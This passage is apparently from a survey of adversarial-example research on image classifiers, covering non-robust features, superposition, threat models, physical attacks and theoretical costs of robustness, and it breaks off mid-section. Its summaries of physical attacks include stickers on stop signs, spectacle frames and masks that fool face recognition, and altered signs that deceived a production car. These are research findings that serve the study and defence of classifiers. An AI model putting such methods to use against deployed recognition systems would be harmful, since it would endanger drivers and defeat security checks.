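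In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network gave it a wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. Yet when they chose the wrong labels at random, a new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

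They also shifted every label by one place, so that each picture of a cat was labelled "deer". A network that relied on the visible animal would call real cats deer and score close to zero. The network trained on these pictures labelled 43.7% of test images correctly, which it can only have learned to do from the perturbations. On nine broad groups of ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 87.9% after training with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones.

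This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on different samples of the same kind of image would find the same fragile patterns, and a change that reverses a pattern would fool them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the label-shifted images they had made with one ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the true labels best.

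The commentary *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* objects that the new network may simply be copying the old one, whose answers supply all the labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the result holds across different network designs, so the new network must be copying features, as they claim, rather than weights.

These features may not all belong to the objects in the pictures. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that artefacts such as lens flares can also help prediction. Some of the patterns may be real properties that people cannot perceive, while others may be by-products of how deep networks process images. He argues that researchers need a theory to tell them apart.

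### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attackers can also find adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. He trained ten extra networks of the same design from different random starting weights. For an image with correct label y and target t, his attack lowered

L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten extra networks

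so it looked for a change that fools the network f while leaving the other ten right. At a budget of 8 brightness steps it succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of these attacks also worked on a newly trained network. For ordinary PGD the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

When Nakkiran repeated the label-shifting experiment with these examples, the new network gave the true label for only 2.5% of test images. It gave the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible content alone. Even with ordinary PGD examples, the network in this experiment followed the visible content more often (40.4%) than the perturbation (23.7%). The order was reversed in ℓ2, so whether the network follows the content or the perturbation more often seems to depend on the attack.

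He also built a task in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet18 until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data, so overfitting alone produced the adversarial examples in this task.

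Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They had claimed only that enough adversarial examples come from useful features for the problem to remain even if researchers fixed every bug. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, which strengthens the evidence for a link between transfer and useful features.

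In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure how common each kind is, which had been unclear until then. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights and compare the copies' average answer before and after the attack. If the average changes about as much as it would between real images of the two classes, the attack has altered a feature that all the networks use. If it hardly changes, the adversarial example is a bug specific to the attacked network.

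They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. The table shows accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and the share of successful attacks that count as bugs at the loosest of their three thresholds.

| Budget in brightness steps | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: bugs | Sharpness-aware: accuracy | Sharpness-aware: bugs |
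|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Attacks that make very small changes to an image mostly exploit bugs, and sharpness-aware training removes many of them. This makes no difference at the usual limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel, because almost every successful attack then works through shared features. Reaching those features took an average change of 3.3 steps per pixel with or without sharpness-aware training, but 13 on an adversarially trained network. The measure relies on separately trained copies learning the same features, so it cannot detect a useful feature that only one copy has learned.

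Crawford and colleagues also weaken the 2019 claim by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial vulnerability is largely a property of the dataset. When Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the robust version of CIFAR-10, a network trained on it kept only 2.0% accuracy under attacks of 8 brightness steps, while the adversarially trained network used to make the images kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks again worked through non-robust features. A set of images evidently does not determine which features a network will learn from it, so cleaning the training data in this way is not enough to secure a network.

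### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. Researchers who study how networks work internally often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more than n features along overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition.

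Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another. Suppose the direction for "ostrich" overlaps slightly, by 0.1, with those for 50 unrelated features. An attacker who activates each of the 50 by 0.1 adds 0.01 to "ostrich" per feature, or 0.5 in total. On ordinary images few of the 50 are active at once, so the network can learn a threshold that filters out the interference. An attacker can activate them all together, then do the same at the next layer.

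Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The networks represented more features when each feature was rarer in the data, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. Across 30 networks trained this way, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, with a dip at the point where features pair up in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension, so causation runs both ways in these toy networks. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well.

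The evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to ResNet18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different limits on perturbation size. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity from a few entries in a long list of features, and its error should be larger when more features overlap. The error was smaller in more robust networks. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through interference between features.

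Nobody can yet reduce superposition in a real network and see whether the network becomes more robust, so the link between superposition and vulnerability in ResNet18 remains a correlation. The reconstruction error is also only a proxy for superposition. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues hold, the autoencoder has fewer features to rebuild, and its error should fall for that reason alone.

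### Regions that fill image space

Salvatore and colleagues ask which images a network classifies as a cat with high confidence, including images that look like nothing recognisable. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the class's probability passes 90%.

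They then estimate in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the samples' principal directions. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.4. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. A different estimate based on distances between neighbouring samples gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

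If the region for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any image should lie close to it. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of differing robustness. More robust networks had regions of lower dimension, which lay farther from a random starting point. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, had regions just as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

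The correlation is clear, but the sampling method produces part of it. The samples start as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, each sample needs only a tiny change to pass the 90% threshold, so the samples remain almost as varied as the noise. High dimension, short distance and poor robustness may therefore all measure the same weakness. The threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which usually give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%.

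Salvatore and colleagues use a simplified model to show how dimension could cause vulnerability. In the model, the squared distance from a random point to a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual limit of 8 brightness steps allows a change with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.7. The model correctly shows distance shrinking as dimension rises, but it doesn't explain why adversarial examples lie as close as they do.

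### Tests that could separate the accounts

The label-shifting experiment rules out overfitting as the only cause of adversarial examples. If they arose only because a network's boundary had fitted accidents of its training set, new networks trained on them would not have learned to recognise real images, but they did. Nakkiran's examples show that not every adversarial example contains a useful pattern.

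The superposition and non-robust-feature explanations are harder to tell apart. An attacker who adds interference might also add traces of real features, which is how Gorton and Lewis explain the label-shifting result. Testing a network whose features do not overlap would settle the question. If superposition is the main cause, the network should be robust after ordinary training. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it should still be easy to fool, because an attacker can reverse a fragile feature even when the network stores it separately.

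The account based on dimension could be tested in a similar way. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to shrink its regions. If someone shrank a network's regions without training on adversarial examples and the network became robust, dimension would look like a cause of vulnerability rather than a symptom of it.

The accounts also imply different defences. If linearity or tilting were the main problem, less linear networks or stronger regularisation should help, but neither has so far worked without a large loss of accuracy. Bugs are the easiest to defend against. Crawford and colleagues found that random cropping, small rotations and similar changes restored the correct label for 86% of the non-transferring examples, but for only 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. If superposition were the problem, a defender would have to give up some of the extra capacity that networks gain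 by packing features together.

The view that networks rely on non-robust features best explains the history of failed defences. A detector or image-cleaning step added after training leaves the classifier relying on the same fragile patterns. Adversarial training, the approach that has lasted, penalises the classifier for using them. On this view, a defender has to make the network ignore information that does predict the label, so some loss of accuracy on unperturbed inputs is to be expected. The defender also has to specify which information to ignore, and a perturbation budget does this only crudely because it covers only one kind of change.

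## The view that the wrong problem was being studied

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most research on defences had studied an abstract game with little connection to security, because real attackers need not keep to a perturbation budget. In this game, the attacker must start from an image drawn at random from the data and stay within the budget. They found these rules, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers. Many papers gave security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing example of a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible.

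### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an original input. They divide attackers into five classes according to the inputs each attacker can use.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes nobody can notice | None found |
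| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | Getting past face-recognition cameras in disguise while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

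People who illegally stream films and sport crop the picture or record a television screen, because their viewers tolerate obvious changes. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. A subtle change may escape notice for longer, but an attacker whose subtle change fails can try a visible one or start from a different image.

A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Few viewers would notice if a photograph moved one pixel to the left, but wherever black meets white, that shift changes a pixel by the full brightness range, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 steps.

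Gilmer and colleagues then took the examples that earlier papers had used to justify their work, and asked whether someone with the stated goal would choose a small perturbation:

- To make self-driving cars miss a stop sign, an attacker can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs down, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.
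- Malware authors can rewrite their programs freely as long as they still work, and have no reason to stay close to a randomly chosen malicious file.
- An intruder who wears patterned spectacles to impersonate an employee still has to get past any human guard. A good prosthetic disguise could fool both the guard and the camera.
- A driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people may review the photographs. A clear spray that overexposes the plate would defeat the reviewers too.
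- A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum. A bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would notice, which makes ordinary forgery more attractive.

The researchers call these sketches a first, cursory step, and some are debatable. For instance, a city will soon replace a missing stop sign, while a few stickers might stay up for months. But earlier papers had rarely discussed such alternatives.

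### Ordinary mistakes and how often attackers appear

In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it increases errors on unaltered images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, an ordinary network misclassified 4.7% of unaltered test images and an adversarially trained one misclassified 9.2%. An attacker submitting random test images would therefore need about 21 attempts on average to fool the first network and about 11 to fool the second.

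Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with the others about how much this matters and set out his own view in a separate passage. He thinks the number of inputs a classifier gets wrong matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM produces a single altered image from each original, a tiny share of all possible inputs, yet it fools most undefended networks. He suggests that developers estimate how often an attacker will be present and choose a network accordingly.

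The same two networks can illustrate the calculation. Under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero and the adversarially trained network's to 70.9%. If attackers supply a share p of all inputs, the adversarially trained network is right more often when

0.709p + 0.908(1 − p) > 0.953(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 6%. This treats all mistakes as equally costly, which they seldom are, and it assumes that attackers stay within the budget.

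### Changes that the budget leaves out

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested attacks that rotate and shift images instead. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, and tried 775 combinations on every image. The table compares ordinary networks with networks trained on PGD examples in the ℓ∞ norm.

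| Network | Unaltered images | Worst of 10 random combinations | Worst of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 98.7% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 80.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, training against small pixel changes left the network much more vulnerable to rotations and shifts than ordinary training did. Attackers don't need gradients to find damaging rotations and shifts, and gradients are a poor guide to them. When Engstrom and colleagues used gradients to search for the worst rotation and shift, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 62.7% of images correctly, because the search got stuck at local maxima of the loss.

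A defender who expects rotations can make a network more robust to them. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image, then took the most common prediction across several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image. Accuracy under the full search rose from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. But the attacker chooses the kind of change after the defence is built, so the defender may not have prepared for it.

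Gilmer and colleagues made the same point with Mądry's MNIST network, which nobody had then broken within its ℓ∞ limit. They altered only background pixels, leaving the digits easy to read, and accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It needed no access to the network's weights and took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake. Sharma and Chen had already fooled this network with small changes measured in other norms.

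An attacker can also leave the original object untouched and add something beside it. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a printed sticker that made a classifier identify a photograph of a tabletop as a toaster with 99% confidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that Brown and others designed the sticker by optimising its average effect over many images, positions and transformations. The sticker therefore works in scenes the attacker has never seen.

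To find out how defences cope with a range of attacks, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks. They used nine kinds of attack, including three norms, colour shifts and elastic distortions, each at 20 strengths. For every one of the 180 attacks P, they compared a defence's accuracy with that of a small network trained specifically against that attack:

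competitiveness ratio = 100 × accuracy of the defence under P / accuracy of the specialised network under P

The best defence scored 67.8 on average across all attacks, but no defence scored more than 3.3 against the attack it handled worst. Since the specialised network can't be more than 100% accurate, every defence was at most 3.3% accurate against at least one attack. Random guessing among ten classes would be 10% accurate, but a network can do worse because the attacker steers it towards wrong answers.

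None of the defences had been trained on all nine kinds of attack, so the test measures how well robustness carries over to unfamiliar changes. The methods that raised accuracy within the norm ball helped much less on this test. In separate experiments, a million extra synthetic images improved the average score but not the worst one, and larger networks often did worse than smaller ones. Talluri still ranked worst-case robustness to multiple attacks as the field's largest gap in 2026, though the ranking used Talluri's own scoring scheme.

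Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, not just a slightly altered one. Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and attackers would have full access to it. An attack would succeed only if every human judge agreed on what the image showed and the classifier confidently gave the other answer. The classifier could abstain on any attacker's image, but on no more than 20% of a set of ordinary images. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. These rules remove the need to define a small change, but they require people to judge every attack.

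### Spoofing with physical objects

Physical attacks are evidence for both sides. They show that adversarial examples can work outside a computer, but successful attacks often need changes that anybody can see.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered photographs on an office printer and photographed them with a phone held roughly straight in front of the page. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that a "large fraction" still fooled the network. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and limits of 2 to 16 brightness steps on the changes, but printing destroyed the changes made by ordinary FGSM and PGD. An attack that computed the loss from photographs of the printouts instead often reduced accuracy to zero.

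Road signs are harder to attack because a car sees them from changing distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and others put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. The same month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that existing physical attacks did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They thought a car would misread an altered sign only within a small range of distances.

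The two groups were partly testing different things. A classifier labels a picture of a sign, whereas a detector first has to find the sign in a whole scene. In October, Lu's group used data from the sticker experiment for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), whose title gives the result. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled two standard detectors with both physical objects and digital images, though they had to alter them heavily. The dispute therefore ended with evidence that attacks can work from different viewpoints if the attacker does not need them to be subtle.

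Sharif and colleagues printed a patterned spectacle frame and fixed it to an ordinary pair of glasses. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports that wearers could avoid recognition or pass for someone else, in one case against a commercial system whose workings the attacker did not know. Simulations suggest that such success depends heavily on conditions. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), one impersonation attack succeeded 98.6% of the time against the network it was made for when only the lighting varied. When lighting and head position both varied, it succeeded 57.9% of the time against that network, and 5.9% and 13.0% of the time against two others.

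Attacks on commercial products have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a production car's sign recognition on the road, and claims to be the first such demonstration. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reported a larger test of commercial systems. Published attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but overall they succeeded much less often than academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store a sign's location. If a car stores a stop sign after detecting it once, an attacker has to hide the sign in every frame. The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign.

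Researchers were still extending the attacks to deployed systems in 2026. *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a patterned face mask for impersonation, which its designers tested on commercial platforms. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that most work on using such attacks for privacy still alters digital photographs. These researchers' demonstrations don't show how often criminals use the same methods.

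### The norm ball as a minimum requirement

The reply from Carlini and colleagues is that the norm ball sets a minimum. If B is the set of changes within the budget, and A is a larger set that contains B, then

max over δ in A of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≥ max over δ in B of L(θ, x + δ, y)

so a network that fails within the budget also fails against the freer attacker. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to score. They had hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems.

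Carlini and colleagues also value worst-case tests for a reason unrelated to security, which is that the results show how far machine vision is from human vision. They add that a defence should be judged by its own claims. Fooling a network with changes outside the range the defence claims to cover may show that the defence has limited use, but doesn't break it.

The inequality holds only if the attacker can make every change in B. An attacker who uploads a file can set each pixel, but one standing in front of a camera cannot, and printing can destroy small changes. A network could therefore fail the norm-ball test and still be safe from a particular physical attacker. Meeting the minimum can also make a network worse in other ways, as it did for rotated MNIST digits.

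The criticism is stronger as a judgement of the research's value than as an explanation of its failure. For attackers who control the pixels, the realistic problem includes the norm-ball problem, so it is at least as hard. Choosing to study the easier norm-ball problem therefore cannot explain why nobody solved it, but it helps to explain why adversarial training, which partly solved it, did not become a general defence. Proofs that cover only a norm ball have the same limitation.

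### Protecting the system around the classifier

A product can be reasonably secure even if its classifier is not. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. They found that simpler attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many weaknesses came from how ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. The researchers recommend making attacks cost more than they are worth, as security engineers do for other software.

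One way is to limit attempts. Evtimov and colleagues seldom succeeded on their first try, even with complete knowledge of a system, so they suggest that the system should stop responding after several wrong inputs. As a rough estimate, if every attempt had the same chance of success, the median of six attempts for random lines on MNIST digits would mean about an 11% chance per attempt, and a limit of three would hold the attacker's overall chance to about 29%. The limit helps less if the attacker can practise on a copy of the network.

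A second sensor forces the attacker to fool two kinds of measurement. Apple's face unlock, for example, checks a depth map as well as a picture. This makes an attack harder but not impossible, since *Adversarial Camouflage* describes 3D-printed face coverings that can evade both face recognition and spoofing detectors. Video offers another check, because physical adversarial examples often work in one frame and fail in the next, as Evtimov and colleagues noticed. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects between frames made attacks on cars harder, but carefully designed attacks still succeeded.

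People can also catch errors if the system is designed to let them. A voice assistant can announce each command it receives, a guard can compare a face with the matching photograph, and users of a social network can report what its filter missed. Such checks suit decisions that can wait or be reversed. A car approaching a junction has to act before anyone could check how it read a sign, so its designers have to make sure that it can handle a misread sign safely.

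## What robustness costs in data, computation and accuracy

Limits on attempts and human checks reduce the damage that a fooled classifier can do, but a classifier that is hard to fool would still be worth having at the right price. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

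1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data identifies it, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

The theorems about high-dimensional geometry concern the first possibility. Under the second and third, a robust network exists but may be impractical to obtain, while people who favour the fourth expect robustness to eventually require less data and computation and sacrifice less accuracy. Most of the evidence for large requirements or losses consists of theorems about tasks that researchers constructed for the purpose. Such theorems prove that these requirements or losses can arise, but we need measurements to find out whether they arise with photographs.

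### How many examples robustness takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies one of the simplest classification tasks. One class is centred on θ, a list of d numbers that are each about 1 in size, and the other is centred on −θ. Each input is its class's centre plus independent Gaussian noise in every number. The noise has standard deviation σ, which may grow in proportion to the fourth root of d.

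The learner isn't given θ, but can estimate it from a single example x with label y (1 or −1) by taking w = y · x. It then classifies a new input x′ by the sign of the score w₁x′₁ + … + w_d x′_d.

Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. Any one entry of w is nearly useless on its own, because its noise is five times as large as the true value. But over 10,000 entries, the true values add up to a score of about 10,000 for the right class, while the noise in the score has a standard deviation of only about 2,550, so the classifier is wrong on roughly one input in 20,000.

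An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.5, a tenth of the noise, can shift the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. Those entries are mostly noise and have an average absolute value of about 4.1, so the shift is about 20,000, enough to flip nearly every answer. The defender has to reduce the noise in w by averaging more examples. With 25 examples, the noise in each entry drops from 5 to 1, and the average absolute value drops to about 1.2. The attacker can then reduce the score by only about 5,800, which leaves it at about six times the noise in the score.

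If d grows sixteenfold, σ can double and one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. But reducing the noise in each entry to 1 then takes 100 examples instead of 25, so the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows as √d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method does much better than averaging. Any algorithm with fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, gets about half of the attacked inputs wrong. With so few examples, the best estimate of every entry of θ is smaller than the budget ε. The attacker can therefore subtract that estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, after which the training examples give no way to tell the classes apart. The same change works against every algorithm trained on those examples, so attacks transfer between models even in this simple task.

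Their experiments on images suggest the same conclusion. They adversarially trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. The networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy, and on SVHN clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. One CIFAR-10 network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, compared with about 87% on unaltered ones.

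The number of examples needed for robust accuracy also depends on the kind of data. In a second constructed task, where every input number is 1 or −1, rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

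The √d bound applies to algorithms that have to work for most possible values of θ. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may be less noisy than their clouds, and that a learner with some prior knowledge of images could manage with fewer examples. Bubeck and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of examples needed when a robust classifier exists somewhere on a finite list of candidates. A learner with unlimited computing time can test every candidate on the training data, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of examples. They counted this as evidence against the second possibility. The record networks for CIFAR-10, trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, also suggest that developers can supply a good part of the extra data that robustness requires.

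More data can nevertheless widen the gap in loss between robust and ordinary models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared the two using linear models on unaltered inputs. If a feature averages μ for one class and −μ for the other, ordinary training gives it full weight, with whichever sign fits the training examples. Robust training gives it weight only if its average in those examples exceeds the budget ε, because otherwise the attacker can cancel it.

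If ε is larger than μ, more examples lead ordinary training to use the feature and robust training to drop it, so the gap keeps growing towards a fixed limit. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap grows at first and then shrinks to zero. Chen and colleagues proved this for a loss equal to the negative of the score, which differs from accuracy. The theorem does not cover robust accuracy, which may well improve with the same data.

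### Classifiers that are hard to find or slow to run

For the third possibility, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task by hiding two classes in d-dimensional Gaussian noise. They picked a few directions at random and placed the classes far apart along them, so anyone who knows the directions can tell the classes apart even after large changes to the input.

The directions are hard to find because, along them, each class has many of the same moments (mean, variance and averages of higher powers) as Gaussian noise. For example, a number that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean, variance and average cube as a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two first differ in their average fourth power. The data therefore resemble noise to a learner that does not know the directions. A simple linear classifier can still separate the classes, but it is not robust to attack.

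Their proof covers algorithms in the statistical query model, which never look at individual examples. Such an algorithm submits a function of the input and the label, and receives the function's average over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent fits this model because it relies on average gradients, and most other known learning methods fit it too. The number of queries needed to find a robust classifier for the hidden directions grows exponentially with d, even if the answers are extremely precise. Yet the number of examples that would be enough to identify a robust classifier grows only as a power of d, as do the data and time needed to learn a non-robust one.

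Some methods, such as copying the label of the nearest training example, fall outside the model. Bubeck and colleagues believed that these would fail too, but could not prove it. Later the same year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction on algorithms with a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier in its new task tolerates changes about as large as the inputs, but finding that classifier still takes too much computation.

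Photographs can't be entirely like these tasks, because adversarial training with gradient descent has reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while no efficient algorithm achieves any robustness in the cryptographic version. Closing the rest of the gap may be hard in this sense, but nobody has shown that it is. The forecast that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take 10³⁰ operations is an extrapolation from training runs, with no theorem behind it.

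Robustness may require a more complex classifier as well as more demanding training. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a simple example in which each input number equals the label, 1 or −1, with a probability of 51% and its opposite with a probability of 49%. With 40,000 numbers, the sum averages 800 in the label's direction and has a standard deviation of 200, so its sign almost always matches the label. An attacker who changes every number by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. No linear classifier reliably withstands this attack, but a classifier that first rounds every number to 1 or −1 loses no accuracy.

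In Nakkiran's example, linear classifiers that add up more of the input numbers are more accurate but also easier to attack. The trade-off disappears if the classifier can round the numbers first, so it comes from the type of classifier, not the data. Nakkiran suggested that the trade-off in today's networks might have the same cause.

In a more extreme example, the input is a string of bits z plus a small number that reveals the label g(z), where g is a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can use the small number. An attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to compute g, which would take exponential time even if the classifier didn't have to be learned. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and considers a milder version more realistic, in which g is only too hard for networks of a certain size. Experiments with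 network size by Mądry's group fit the milder version on MNIST but give it little support on CIFAR-10.

### A task in which accuracy has to suffer

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a task in which robustness lowers accuracy however much data and computation the defender has. The label y is again 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1. With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, the arithmetic is as follows:

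1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.
2. The average of all 900 has a mean of 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or 0.033. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.
3. An attacker moves every weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class. The mean becomes −0.1y, and the sign is right only 0.1% of the time.
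4. The same change can't reverse the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, attacked or not.

Combining the features more cleverly does not avoid the problem. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such ordinary inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies at most a fifth of them. Because the attacked inputs look the same but belong to the opposite class, it classifies at most a fifth of those correctly. The attacked inputs come from the other 95% of the data, which limits robust accuracy to 19%. In general, if the clean error rate is δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack.

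That theorem concerns an artificial task, but Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour on images. A linear classifier trained to distinguish 5s from 7s in MNIST gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. Ordinary classifiers trained on only the most informative pixels were robust without any adversarial examples, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but as more were added, the clean accuracy of the robust networks fell below that of ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues later derived this kind of widening gap for simpler models.

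### Whether the images force a trade-off

In the task with 900 weak features, a permitted change can turn an input of one class into a typical input of the other. Yang and colleagues found a gap between the classes of CIFAR-10 and similar gaps in three other datasets, which suggests that standard image sets don't have this property. The table gives the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images with different labels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the ImageNet classes.

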